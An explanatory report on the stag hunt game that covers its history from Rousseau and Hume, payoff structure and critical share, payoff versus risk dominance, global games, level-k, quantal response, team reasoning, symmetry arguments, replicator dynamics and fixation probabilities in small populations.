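# How Cooperation Emerges in the Stag Hunt among Boundedly Rational Agents

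## What is the stag hunt, and what makes it a dilemma?

The stag hunt is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who goes for the stag while the other goes for a hare gets nothing. Economists, philosophers and biologists use the game to study cooperation that benefits everyone who takes part but is risky for each of them because the others may not cooperate. Some writers call it the assurance game.

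### The story and its relatives

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which imagines early people hunting a deer. Each hunter understands that "he must remain faithful to his post", yet if a hare passes within reach, he runs after it without scruple. Rousseau's hunters hardly think of the next day, so the one who deserts chases the hare without weighing it against a share of venison.

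Rousseau's story needs many more details before it becomes a game. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, lists what Rousseau leaves open: the value of a hare and of a share of the deer, the chance that a full hunting party succeeds, and whether two hunters might chase the same hare. The usual assumptions are that a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on what the others do and that nobody can catch a deer alone. The hunters also cannot watch each other. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, they lose track of each other on the way, and each must guess whether the other is keeping to the plan.

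David Hume described two similar situations about fifteen years before Rousseau, in Book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, which Hume Texts Online reproduces. In one, two men row a boat, "tho' they have never given promises to each other". They get where they are going if both row, but if one rests, the other wastes his effort. Hume thought such conventions arise gradually, as people repeatedly find that breaking them is inconvenient.

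Hume's other example is a meadow that two neighbours own in common and want to drain. Each can see that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part, so they can come to an agreement. Hume thought a thousand neighbours could not, partly because so many people can hardly work out a joint plan and partly because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The stag hunt lacks this second temptation, because a hunter who deserts gets no venison. Hume thought that, unlike the two rowers, the thousand neighbours needed a government, with magistrates who make people do what is in their common interest.

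Situations other than hunting can have the same structure. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) mentions a producer who can consume his own goods or take them to a market that is worth the trip only if others come too, and a worker whose effort is wasted unless enough of the team also works. Skyrms sees the whole problem of founding or reforming a social contract as a stag hunt, in which people can put energy into the new arrangement or stay with the old one at no risk.

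### The payoffs

Four numbers describe the two-player game. Each entry below is what the row player receives; the game looks the same from the other side.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | R | S |
| **Hunt hare** | T | P |

A stag hunt is any such game with R > T ≥ P > S, the ordering given in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015). Hunting stag together gives the highest payoff, and hunting stag alone gives the lowest. T equals P if the payoff from hunting hare doesn't depend on what the partner does. T may also be a little higher than P, because a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag has no competition for the hares. Skyrms counts both cases as stag hunts.

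This report uses two example games throughout. In both, hunting stag yields 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 if not. Hunting hare always yields 1 in the *hare-1 game* and 3 in the *hare-3 game*, which has the payoffs Skyrms uses.

| Your choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag (both games) | 4 | 0 |
| Hare in the hare-1 game | 1 | 1 |
| Hare in the hare-3 game | 3 | 3 |

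### Three equilibria and a critical share

A player's *best response* is the action with the highest payoff for that player, given what the partner does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own action.

If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from 4 to 1 in the hare-1 game and from 4 to 3 in the hare-3 game, so joint stag is an equilibrium. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops to 0, so joint hare is also an equilibrium. If one hunts stag and the other hare, each would do better by switching alone, so this is not an equilibrium.

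Both equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone ends up worse off. This makes it hard to discard either one on formal grounds. Game theorists have proposed many refinements of Nash equilibrium, which are extra tests that a reasonable equilibrium should pass, but van Damme and Carlsson point out that strict equilibria pass all the established ones.

What a player should do therefore depends on how likely the partner is to hunt stag. Suppose that chance is q, either because the player believes so or because the partner comes at random from a population in which a fraction q hunts stag. Then, on average:

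- hunting stag pays qR + (1 − q)S;
- hunting hare pays qT + (1 − q)P.

Stag is better when q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S). The left side is what a player loses by deserting a willing partner, weighted by the chance of having one. The right side is what a player loses by hunting stag alone, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for q gives the *critical share*, the fraction of stag hunters above which stag is the better choice:

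**critical share = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))**

In the hare-1 game, this threshold is (1 − 0) / ((4 − 1) + (1 − 0)) = 1/4. In the hare-3 game, it is (3 − 0) / ((4 − 3) + (3 − 0)) = 3/4. A player should hunt stag if he thinks the chance that the other player will do so is greater than 1/4 in the hare-1 game, or greater than 3/4 in the hare-3 game.

At the critical share, hunting stag and hunting hares have the same average payoff, which produces a third equilibrium. In this *mixed equilibrium*, each player hunts stag with probability equal to the critical share, and neither can gain by changing strategy. The players hunt stag more often in the hare-3 game than in the hare-1 game, even though stag is less attractive there, because each player's probability has to leave the *other* player indifferent, and that takes a more reliable partner when hares are worth more. The average payoff is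 1 in the hare-1 game and 3 in the hare-3 game, the same as from hunting hares. The equilibrium is not robust. If either player hunts stag slightly more often than the critical share, the other's best response is to hunt stag every time, and if slightly less often, to hunt hares every time. The mixed equilibrium is mainly useful as the dividing line between the two pure equilibria.

Writers on the stag hunt scale the payoffs in different ways, and the critical share helps translate between them. Van Damme and Carlsson give joint success a value of 1, failure 0 and the safe action x, so x is the critical share. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, set the safe action at 0 and subtract a "task difficulty" from the payoff of the risky one. This difficulty equals the critical share, which is 1/4 in the hare-1 game and 3/4 in the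 hare-3 game. Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, put joint stag at 1 and joint hare at 0, so a lone stag hunter gets −1/3 in the hare-1 game and −3 in the hare-3 game. In Wang and colleagues' version, the dilemma disappears when the difficulty is above 1, where joint hare is the only equilibrium, or below 0, where joint stag is.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

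There are two natural reasons to prefer one equilibrium to the other, and John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave them their standard names in 1988. The *payoff-dominant* equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff. In a stag hunt, that is always joint stag, since R > P.

The *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one whose action does best against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. It is joint stag if the critical share is below one half and joint hare if it is above. An equivalent test for two players is to multiply together what each would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

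| | Hare-1 game | Hare-3 game |
|---|---|---|
| Critical share | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Stag against a fifty-fifty partner | 2 | 2 |
| Hare against a fifty-fifty partner | 1 | 3 |
| Product of losses from leaving joint stag | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Product of losses from leaving joint hare | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | Joint stag | Joint stag |
| Risk-dominant equilibrium | Joint stag | Joint hare |

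In the hare-1 game the two criteria agree. Joint stag is the better outcome, and stag is also the better choice for a player with no idea what the partner will do. The players can still end up hunting hares, but only if each strongly doubts that the other will hunt stag. In the hare-3 game the criteria conflict, because both players prefer joint stag but a cautious player would hunt hare. Theorists disagree about which equilibrium fully rational players should choose in that case.

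Van Damme and Carlsson give an example of why people might choose the safe option. You can accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but the critical share is 9/10, so accepting has a positive expected payoff only if the stranger is more than 90% likely to accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

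Risk dominance sorts games into only two groups, and sometimes a finer measure is useful. If a hare were worth 1.9, the critical share would be 0.475 and joint stag would still be risk-dominant, but by a much smaller margin than in the hare-1 game. The concept of *p-dominance* captures this difference. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) introduced it in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* while studying players who lack common knowledge, meaning that they cannot be sure what the others know, or what the others think they know. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define an equilibrium as p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best response whenever that player believes the others will play theirs with probability at least p. For a population, it is simpler to apply the term to actions. An action is p-dominant if it is the unique best response whenever at least a fraction p of the population plays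 it.

In the hare-1 game, stag is p-dominant for every p above 1/4 and hare only for p above 3/4. In the hare-3 game, these thresholds are reversed. The risk-dominant action is the one that is 1/2-dominant. The lower the p at which an action becomes p-dominant, the fewer players need to choose it before everyone else should too.

### How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma

The better-known model of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms uses these payoffs:

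| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Here T > R, so a player's best outcome is to defect on someone who cooperates. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. It is therefore the best response whatever the partner does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Trust doesn't change this, because a player who is certain the partner will cooperate still does better by defecting.

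In a stag hunt, the two hunters' interests do not conflict. A player who is certain that the partner will hunt stag wants to hunt stag too, so once both are doing it, neither has a reason to switch. Cooperation can still fail because each hunter's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If both expect the other to hunt hare, both hunt hare and confirm the expectation, just as expecting cooperation leads both to cooperate.

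The two games are still closely related. Skyrms shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, so that a game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Players either always defect or use a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the partner defects and defects from then on. Two trigger players earn 2 each per round, for a total of 5 each, and two defectors earn 2.5 each. When a trigger player meets a defector, the defector earns 3 in the first round and finishes with 4.5, while the trigger player finishes with 1.5. Since 5 is more than 4.5 and 2.5 is more than 1.5, joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria. The critical share is 2/3, so defection is risk-dominant, and players still need to trust each other enough to start cooperating.

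### Players with limits

The definitions so far assume a player who knows the payoffs, has some idea of what others will do and picks the best response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economic theory as even more capable, with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve the resulting optimisation problem. In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this agent with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. *Bounded rationality* is choice by rules that use limited information, calculation or foresight, and each of these limits matters in a stag hunt.

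Players may observe very little. Suppose 40 per cent of a population hunts stag in the hare-1 game. That is well above the critical share, so hunting stag is the better choice. But a newcomer who judges by three random encounters has about a 22 per cent chance of meeting no stag hunters, and will then conclude that hunting hare is better.

Agents may also *calculate* very little. Someone who copies a prosperous neighbour, or tries both actions and keeps the one that went better, never works out an average payoff and need not know the payoff table. Others know the best response but fail to carry it out. Wang and colleagues count such errors as bounded rationality, along with cognitive and computational limits.

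Players also may not *look far ahead*. In the hare-3 game, someone who hunts stag beside a hare hunter gives up 3 in every round of waiting, and gains 1 in every later round if the partner switches to stag. A patient player might think the later gains justify the wait. A player who responds only to the present situation will never wait, and Rousseau's hunter would not even see that waiting could bring a gain.

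These limits don't necessarily make cooperation harder. As Bairagya and Chakraborty explain, players who know the game and hold true beliefs about each other will reach a Nash equilibrium, but in a stag hunt that could be either joint stag or joint hare. They also argue that limited rationality helped early human hunters. Whether a given limit helps or hurts cooperation depends on the rule the players follow and where they start.

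The question is how people who choose separately, with no authority to direct them, can come to hunt stag together. The hard case is a population in which everyone already hunts hare. Skyrms observes that each hunter would have to change his mind about what the others will do, and that the usual theory of rational choice does not explain how or why that might happen. In the hare-3 game, the first hunter to switch to stag earns 0 instead of 3, and so does the second unless he meets the first. Stag becomes the better choice only after more than three quarters of the population has switched.

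## Where does reasoning about the other player lead?

Suppose first that the two hunters can reason without limit. Each knows the payoffs and always picks the best response to what he expects the other to do. These facts are also *common knowledge*, meaning that both hunters know them, both know that both know them, and so on. The hunters in the hare-3 game still can't work out what to hunt. Gold and Colman (2018) explain why in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. If reasoning singled out one pair of actions, each player could work out the other's part. The pair would then have to be a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise at least one player would be knowingly choosing badly. But joint stag and joint hare are both Nash equilibria, since each action is best for a player who expects the same from the partner. Neither hunter can settle the choice by predicting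 the partner, who faces the same problem.

Gold and Colman find a fallacy in the kind of argument that breaks the tie by assuming the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. In the hare-3 game, that assumption makes hare the better choice. But if the argument were sound, the partner would follow it too and would certainly hunt hare, which contradicts the assumption.

Joint stag also stands out as the best outcome for both players, and the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people are good at coordinating on such *focal points*. But a player has a reason to hunt stag only if the partner will too, so the reasoning is circular again. The risk of hunting stag alone doesn't cause this problem, since it also arises in a game called Hi-Lo, where two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low" and nothing if they differ. High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant,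 and nearly everyone picks it. Yet the standard assumptions give a player no more reason to expect high from the partner than to expect stag in the stag hunt.

### Harsanyi's two answers

In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten published a theory of rational choice meant to select one solution for every game, using only the game's mathematical structure. The theory uses both payoff dominance and risk dominance but ranks payoff dominance first, so it selects joint stag in both running games. Harsanyi and Selten argued that risk matters when players are unsure about each other, but that when one equilibrium is better for everybody, rational players can rely on each other to see it, which removes the uncertainty.

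Harsanyi and Selten used risk dominance for the cases that payoff dominance leaves open, and they supported it with an account of how expectations form. In this account, an outside observer knows that each player expects either joint stag or joint hare, but not how confident each one is, and so treats every degree of confidence as equally likely. In the hare-3 game, a player hunts stag only if his confidence in joint stag is above 3/4, so the observer predicts stag with probability 1/4. The players start from the same prediction. It gives stag an expected payoff of 1 and hare a payoff of 3, so both settle on hare. In the hare-1 game, the observer predicts stag with probability 3/4, which gives stag an expected payoff of 3 and hare a payoff of 1, so both settle on stag.

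The weak point was the ranking. Harsanyi and Selten had added payoff dominance as an extra principle, and they admitted that players could count on it only if it was part of their idea of rationality from the start. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the players are rational as a group. Harsanyi gave the principle up after Robert Aumann argued that even an explicit agreement to hunt stag may carry no information, since a player who means to hunt hare may still want the other to hunt stag. Harsanyi's replacement theory, set out in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy. From these incentives it estimates how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and it selects the most likely one. It does not compare the equilibria's payoffs, and in the hare-3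 game it selects hare.

### A little private noise

Both of Harsanyi's theories depend on thought processes that the theorist has to supply. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson selected an equilibrium without supplying one, by making the players slightly uncertain about the payoffs. In a *global game*, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small private error.

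Keep the stag payoffs at 4 and 0, and let a hare be worth x. Any value of x from −1 to 5 is equally likely, and a negative value means that hares aren't worth the effort of catching. Each hunter looks around the forest and estimates x. The estimates are off by at most 0.1 in either direction, and the two errors are independent and average out to zero. A hunter who estimates x at 3 therefore expects 3 on average from hunting hare. The rest is a matter of ruling out bad choices one after another:

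1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare. Even a partner who is certain to help would make stag worth only 4.
2. Now take a hunter whose estimate is exactly 4. The partner's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, and if it is higher, the partner hunts hare by step 1. The chance of a willing partner is therefore at most 1/2, so stag pays at most 2, while hare pays 4.
3. Hare wins so clearly at 4 that it must also win a little below 4. If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely, hare is the better choice for every estimate above about 3.85. Each hunter can work this out about the other, so a partner with an estimate above 3.85 is now sure to hunt hare. Running step 2 again from there lowers the cut-off to about 3.73, then 3.62, and so on.
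4. A hunter exactly at the cut-off always has at most an even chance of a willing partner, so stag pays him at most 2, and hare pays him the cut-off itself. The cut-off keeps falling for as long as it is above 2.
5. The same thing happens from the other end. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag whatever the partner does. A hunter at exactly 0 has at least an even chance of a willing partner, so stag pays at least 2 and hare pays nothing. This lower cut-off rises until it also reaches 2.

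This reasoning settles the choice for every estimate except exactly 2. Hunters hunt stag if their estimates are near 1, as in the hare-1 game, and hare if they are near 3, as in the hare-3 game. The threshold of 2 is also the hare value at which the critical share is one half, so the players always choose the risk-dominant action.

Making the errors a hundred times smaller only adds more steps to the reasoning, but removing them altogether brings both equilibria back. Van Damme and Carlsson trace this to the loss of common knowledge. A hunter who estimates x at 3 can be sure that it lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and so that stag together beats hare. But his partner's estimate could be as high as 3.2, and a partner with that estimate has to allow for one of 3.4. Six such steps lead to an estimate above 4, where hunting hare is the only sensible choice. The resulting doubt carries back through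 each step, so it affects even two hunters who both know that a hare is worth less than 4.

For games with two players and two actions each, van Damme and Carlsson showed that vanishing noise always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. Shin and colleagues went beyond these games using a number they call the *belief potential*, which measures how readily a belief that begins in rare cases spreads through the players' beliefs about each other. If an equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below the belief potential, it is the only one left. Economists have since used global games to study other coordination problems, such as speculative attacks on a currency (lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare).

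The result depends on the kind of noise. In the version above, both hunters estimate the same thing, so their estimates are correlated. Rousseau's story suggests that each hunter might instead come across an unusually tempting hare, independently of the other. Van Damme and Carlsson also analysed this case and found that joint stag remains an equilibrium if such temptations are rare enough. In the hare-3 game, a hunter who has seen no tempting hare can keep hunting stag as long as the partner's chance of meeting one is at most 1/4. If the hunt needs everyone and each hunter has a 1 per cent chance of being tempted away, a party of up to 29 can still hunt stag. Joint hare also remains an equilibrium, so independent noise does not determine which of the two the hunters will play. Van Damme and Carlsson think the right kind of noise depends on the situation.

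The theories of selection also stop agreeing when there are more than two hunters. Suppose the stag escapes unless all n hunters take part. Under shared noise, each should hunt stag only if a hare is worth less than 4/n. In the hare-1 game, five hunters should therefore hunt hare, since 4/5 is less than 1. Harsanyi and Selten's account of expectations still leads them to hunt stag. In that account, each hunter expects each of the other four to hunt stag with probability 3/4. The probability that all four do so is about 0.32, which is above the 1/4 needed to make stag worthwhile.

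As a description of real hunters, the argument assumes a great deal of rationality. Van Damme and Carlsson concede that Rousseau credits people with much less than their proof requires.

### Reasoning that stops early

*Level-k* models sort players by how many steps of reasoning they take. In the simplest version, level-0 players don't think about their partner and choose at random. A level-1 player best responds to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player best responds to a level-1 partner, and so on.

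A level-1 player expects stag and hare to be equally likely, so he chooses the risk-dominant action, which is stag in the hare-1 game and hare in the hare-3 game. A level-2 player expects this and does the same, as do players at all higher levels. The same happens in *cognitive hierarchy* models, where players expect a mixture of all the levels below them. In the hare-3 game, a level-2 player then expects some partners to choose at random and the rest to hunt hare. He therefore expects fewer than half of them to hunt stag, but stag is the better choice only if more than three quarters do.

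The arithmetic is the same as in the argument from even odds, but there is no contradiction, because a level-1 player doesn't suppose that the partner reasons at all. However, players hold false beliefs. Gold and Colman report that level 1 is the most common level in experiments and level 2 the next, so most players would be underestimating their partners. They also mention a concern that level-0 behaviour may differ from game to game, which matters a lot here because the whole prediction depends on that behaviour. If the conspicuous best outcome led more than three quarters of level-0 players to hunt stag, every higher level would hunt stag in the hare-3 game too.

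Limited players might instead judge each other correctly but choose imprecisely. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into *quantal response equilibrium* in 1995. In its logit form, a player chooses the better action more often the more it pays, but not always. A number λ (lambda) measures precision. At λ = 0 players choose at random. At λ = 1, an action that pays 1 more on average is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and as λ grows without limit, players come to choose the best response every time. In equilibrium, each player's expectations match the partner's actual behaviour. If a hare is worth h, the probability p of hunting stag must therefore satisfy

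**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(4p − h)))**

where 4p is the average payoff from stag. Starting from pure noise and slowly raising the precision gives these probabilities:

| Precision λ | Stag in the hare-1 game | Stag in the hare-3 game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 | 94% | 6% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Against a random partner in the hare-1 game, stag's expected payoff is 1 higher than hare's, so players with a little precision choose stag more often than hare. That makes stag safer, so they choose it even more often. In the hare-3 game, hare's expected payoff is 1 higher, and the same feedback moves players towards hare.

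However, the equation for the hare-3 game gains two more solutions once λ passes about 3.6. One of them corresponds to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and at λ = 4 it has each player hunting stag 97 per cent of the time. No continuous path leads to it from pure noise, so players who gradually become more precise end up hunting hare, but a precise pair that already expects stag can keep hunting it. These results apply to a single play; a population that makes logit choices repeatedly can drift from one equilibrium to another.

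### Asking what "we" should do

So far each hunter has asked what *he* should do, given what the other will probably do. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people sometimes ask instead what *we* should do. A player who uses *team reasoning* finds the pair of actions that is best for both players together and does his part in it. In either running game, that means hunting stag. If it is common knowledge that both players reason this way, they get the stag.

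Team reasoning is different from kindness. Suppose both hunters in the hare-3 game care about the other's payoff as much as their own, and so value each outcome at the average of the two payoffs. Joint stag is still worth 4 and joint hare 3, but a mismatch is now worth 1.5 to each hunter. The critical share falls from 3/4 to 3/8, which makes stag risk-dominant. But joint hare is still an equilibrium, because a kind hunter who expects the other to hunt hare does better for both of them by hunting hare too. Gold and Colman conclude that changing what players want isn't enough, and that the unit that chooses must also change, from the individual to the team.

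Players can seldom be sure that their partner is thinking as a team member. In *Beyond Individual Choice*, Bacharach's description of a game includes how players *frame* it, or describe it to themselves. He supposes that each player thinks in terms of "we" with some probability ω (omega), and that those who do choose what is best for the team on average. Suppose that in the hare-3 game the team is judged by its total payoff and everyone else hunts hare. If the "we" thinkers hunt stag, the team gets 8 when both players are "we" thinkers, 3 when only one is and 6 when neither is, for an average of 6 − 6ω + 8ω². If they hunt hare, the team always gets 6. Hunting stag is therefore better only if ω is above 3/4, the same critical share as before. In the hare-1 game, ω has to be above 1/4. Team reasoning gives players a reason to hunt stag together, but when they are unsure of each other, they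 need as much confidence in their partner as they would without it.

Sugden's version requires that confidence. As Gold and Colman describe it, his players never knowingly make a personal sacrifice for the team, and they join in only if they have reason to believe that the others will too. A public announcement or an established convention could give them that reason. In his later work, an arrangement counts as a team solution if it gives everyone more than they could guarantee themselves alone, even if a better arrangement exists. The worse equilibrium in Hi-Lo therefore counts, but joint hare hunting in the running games doesn't, because it gives each hunter exactly what they can secure alone.

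The main objection to team reasoning is that it assumes what needs explaining. A hunter who already thinks as part of a pair has no dilemma, but this leaves open why he should think that way. Bacharach gave a psychological explanation in which people adopt a frame without choosing it. He expected games with a single best outcome for everyone to bring out the "we" frame. Sugden thought that people can choose to reason as a team, but that rationality doesn't require it.

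The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rationality should say whether the individual or the group ought to act, because an individual can recognise that a group he belongs to could bring about results he prefers to anything he could achieve alone. Gold and Colman doubt that a theory of rationality can do this. They argue that any such theory has to evaluate the results from either the individual's standpoint or the group's, and that choosing the standpoint already settles which of them should act. They suggest that the case for thinking as a group may have to come from morality.

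They also defend team reasoning by arguing that ordinary game theory takes for granted that the individual person is the unit that acts. We can think of a person who makes choices over time as a series of momentary selves with different preferences, who can fail to cooperate just as two hunters can. Most of us still treat the whole person as the one who acts, and instrumental reasoning (working out how to get what one wants) doesn't justify that choice either. I don't see how someone who rejects teams as agents but accepts persons can answer this argument.

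### The argument from symmetry

*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* derives stag hunting without assuming that the players form a team. The two players are equally rational and face the same situation, so each can conclude that the other will choose the same strategy. A *co-action equilibrium* is the strategy with the highest average payoff if both players use it. If both hunt stag with probability p, each earns 4p² + h(1 − p) on average. In the hare-3 game, this is 3 when neither hunts stag and 4 when both always do. The paper describes the average as rising steadily with p, but it first falls to about 2.4 at p = 3/8, where mismatches are common, and then rises. The conclusion still holds because no value of p gives a higher average than p = 1.

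Anatol Rapoport and Douglas Hofstadter had made similar arguments for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. The economist Ken Binmore objected that these arguments allow only outcomes in which both players do the same thing, which turns two separate decisions into one collective decision. The co-action reply is that players may randomise, so they share a strategy but can still take different actions. They do randomise in a prisoner's dilemma with a large enough temptation to defect. The reply is less useful in the stag hunt, where the solution is to hunt stag every time, so the actions always match.

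Another problem is that my choosing stag doesn't cause someone like me to choose it, though it may be good evidence that he will. Gold and Colman note that most decision theorists regard it as irrational to treat such evidence as influence. Two identical reasoners could also both conclude that they should hunt hare, and neither could gain by switching alone. Symmetry guarantees that the hunters make the same choice, but it takes a further assumption to let them choose whether that is stag or hare.

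Two related proposals face the same difficulty. In *strong Stackelberg reasoning*, a player chooses as though the partner could foresee the choice and respond to it, so stag leads to 4 and hare to 3. In *virtual bargaining*, players do what they would have agreed to do if they could have negotiated. Gold and Colman object to virtual bargaining by citing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

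The co-action paper makes a more modest claim about real people, that their behaviour lies between co-action and Nash equilibrium and should be closer to co-action among members of a community who share beliefs and an identity. Psychologists have found that most people expect others to behave as they do. In the hare-3 game, a hunter who thinks there is an 80% chance that his partner will match his choice expects 3.2 from stag and 3 from hare, so he hunts stag. If he thinks the chance is 70%, he expects only 2.8 from stag and hunts hare.

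## Where do imitation and selection take a population?

Hunters can also settle on stag or hare without reasoning about each other. Suppose a large population pairs up at random each day, and each hunter normally goes after the same animal. Now and then, a hunter compares himself with another and copies the other's choice if the other eats better. Alternatively, nobody changes, but hunters who eat better raise more children, who hunt what their parents hunted. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price founded evolutionary game theory on the second idea in the 1970s. Either way, the choice that feeds hunters better becomes more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain that the same equation can describe both processes.

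### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of the population that hunts stag and h the value of a hare. Stag hunters earn 4x on average and hare hunters earn h, so the average over the whole population is 4x² + h(1 − x).

The *replicator equation* assumes that an action spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. For stag, that difference is 4x − 4x² − h(1 − x), which simplifies to (1 − x)(4x − h). Multiplying by x, the share that already hunts stag, gives the speed at which the share changes:

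**dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − h)**

Under imitation, x(1 − x) reflects how often a hunter compares himself with someone who hunts the other animal, and 4x − h is the advantage of stag over hare. The equation follows if hunters switch to the better action with probability proportional to that advantage.

The share stops changing at 0, at 1 and at the critical share, h/4. The table tracks three populations in each game. The unit of time is arbitrary, and would be longer if members of a population compared themselves less often.

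| Starting share of stag hunters | Hare-1 game | Hare-3 game |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Falls, slowly at first; 1% after 5.0 units | Falls quickly; 1% after 1.2 units |
| 50% | Rises; 99% after 2.1 units | Falls; 1% after 2.1 units |
| 80% | Rises quickly; 99% after 1.2 units | Rises, slowly at first; 99% after 5.0 units |

The slow cases start near the critical share. In the hare-1 game, when 20 per cent of the population hunts stag, the average payoff is 0.8 for stag hunters and 1 for hare hunters, so few people switch because they would gain little. As stag hunters become rarer, their payoff drops and the decline speeds up, until hardly any are left to switch.

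An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead the population to it. In the hare-1 game, the basin of joint stag covers every starting share of stag hunters above 1/4, which is three quarters of the possible starting points. In the hare-3 game, it covers only the top quarter. Traulsen and Hauert define the risk-dominant strategy as the one with the larger basin. In these games, that is also the strategy that does better against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare.

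Selection does not necessarily lead a population to the equilibrium that is better for everyone. A hare-3 population that starts with 70 per cent stag hunters loses all of them, although starting with 76 per cent would have led everyone to hunt stag.

The *best-response dynamic* describes hunters who are a little cleverer. At each moment a few of them look at the current population and switch to whichever action is best against it. The share x then changes at rate 1 − x if it is above h/4 and at rate −x if it is below. The speeds are different because a small advantage now attracts as many people as a large one. From 20 per cent in the hare-1 game, the share reaches 1 per cent after 3.0 units instead of 5.0. The basins are the same, because there are only two actions and both dynamics always move towards the one that currently pays more.

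Traulsen and Hauert also note that best responders can take up an action that nobody is using, while imitators can't. This ability doesn't get best responders out of joint hare, because hunting hare is the best response when everybody else hunts hare.

### Why selection cannot start the hunt

Maynard Smith and Price defined an *evolutionarily stable strategy* as one that, once common, a few players using another strategy cannot invade. A common strategy is stable if it does better against itself than the newcomers' strategy does against it. If the two tie, the common strategy must do better against the newcomers than they do against each other.

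Hunting stag and hunting hare are both evolutionarily stable, because joint stag and joint hare are both strict equilibria. Selection can therefore explain why a population of stag hunters keeps hunting stag, but it explains the persistence of hare hunting equally well.

This leaves the origin of stag hunting unexplained, because selection removes hare hunters who switch to stag unless enough of them switch at the same time to exceed the critical share. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) call this critical share an *invasion barrier* in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*. Cooperators usually overcome it by appearing several at a time or by forming clusters in space. They propose that a single cooperator can sometimes overcome it by luck, because real populations are finite.

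### A lone stag hunter in a small population

The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance averages out. In a small population, a stag hunter may have more children than expected from his payoff, and a few such accidents can push the share of stag hunters above the critical level.

Nowak and colleagues model this with the *Moran process*, which biologists use for populations of constant size N. At each step, one randomly chosen individual reproduces, with fitter individuals more likely to be chosen. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy and replaces a randomly chosen individual. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the *intensity of selection*. The game has no effect on reproduction when w = 0, and fitness equals payoff when w = 1.

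If no new strategies appear, the process ends with everyone hunting the same animal. The *fixation probability* is the chance that the descendants of a single newcomer take over. If the game makes no difference, each individual in a population of N has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of everyone, so the fixation probability is 1/N. Selection favours stag replacing hare if a lone stag hunter's fixation probability is higher than 1/N.

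Traulsen and Hauert derive the probability by looking at one step at a time. Suppose there are i stag hunters, each with fitness fᵢ, while each hare hunter has fitness gᵢ. The next time the number of stag hunters changes, it is gᵢ/fᵢ times as likely to fall as to rise. It follows that gaining the next stag hunter improves the chance of a takeover by gᵢ/fᵢ times as much as gaining the last one did. These improvements must add up to 1, because the chance is 0 with no stag hunters and 1 with N of them. The first improvement is the fixation probability ρ (rho) itself, so

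**ρ = 1 / (1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂) + …)**

with N − 1 products in the sum. For ten hunters and w = 0.1, the formula gives these chances, compared with 10 per cent if the game made no difference:

| | Hare-1 game | Hare-3 game |
|---|---|---|
| One stag hunter takes over nine hare hunters | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| One hare hunter takes over nine stag hunters | 5.5% | 12.3% |

In the hare-1 game, selection favours a takeover by stag even though the first stag hunter is certain to earn less than his neighbours. In the hare-3 game it favours a takeover by hare.

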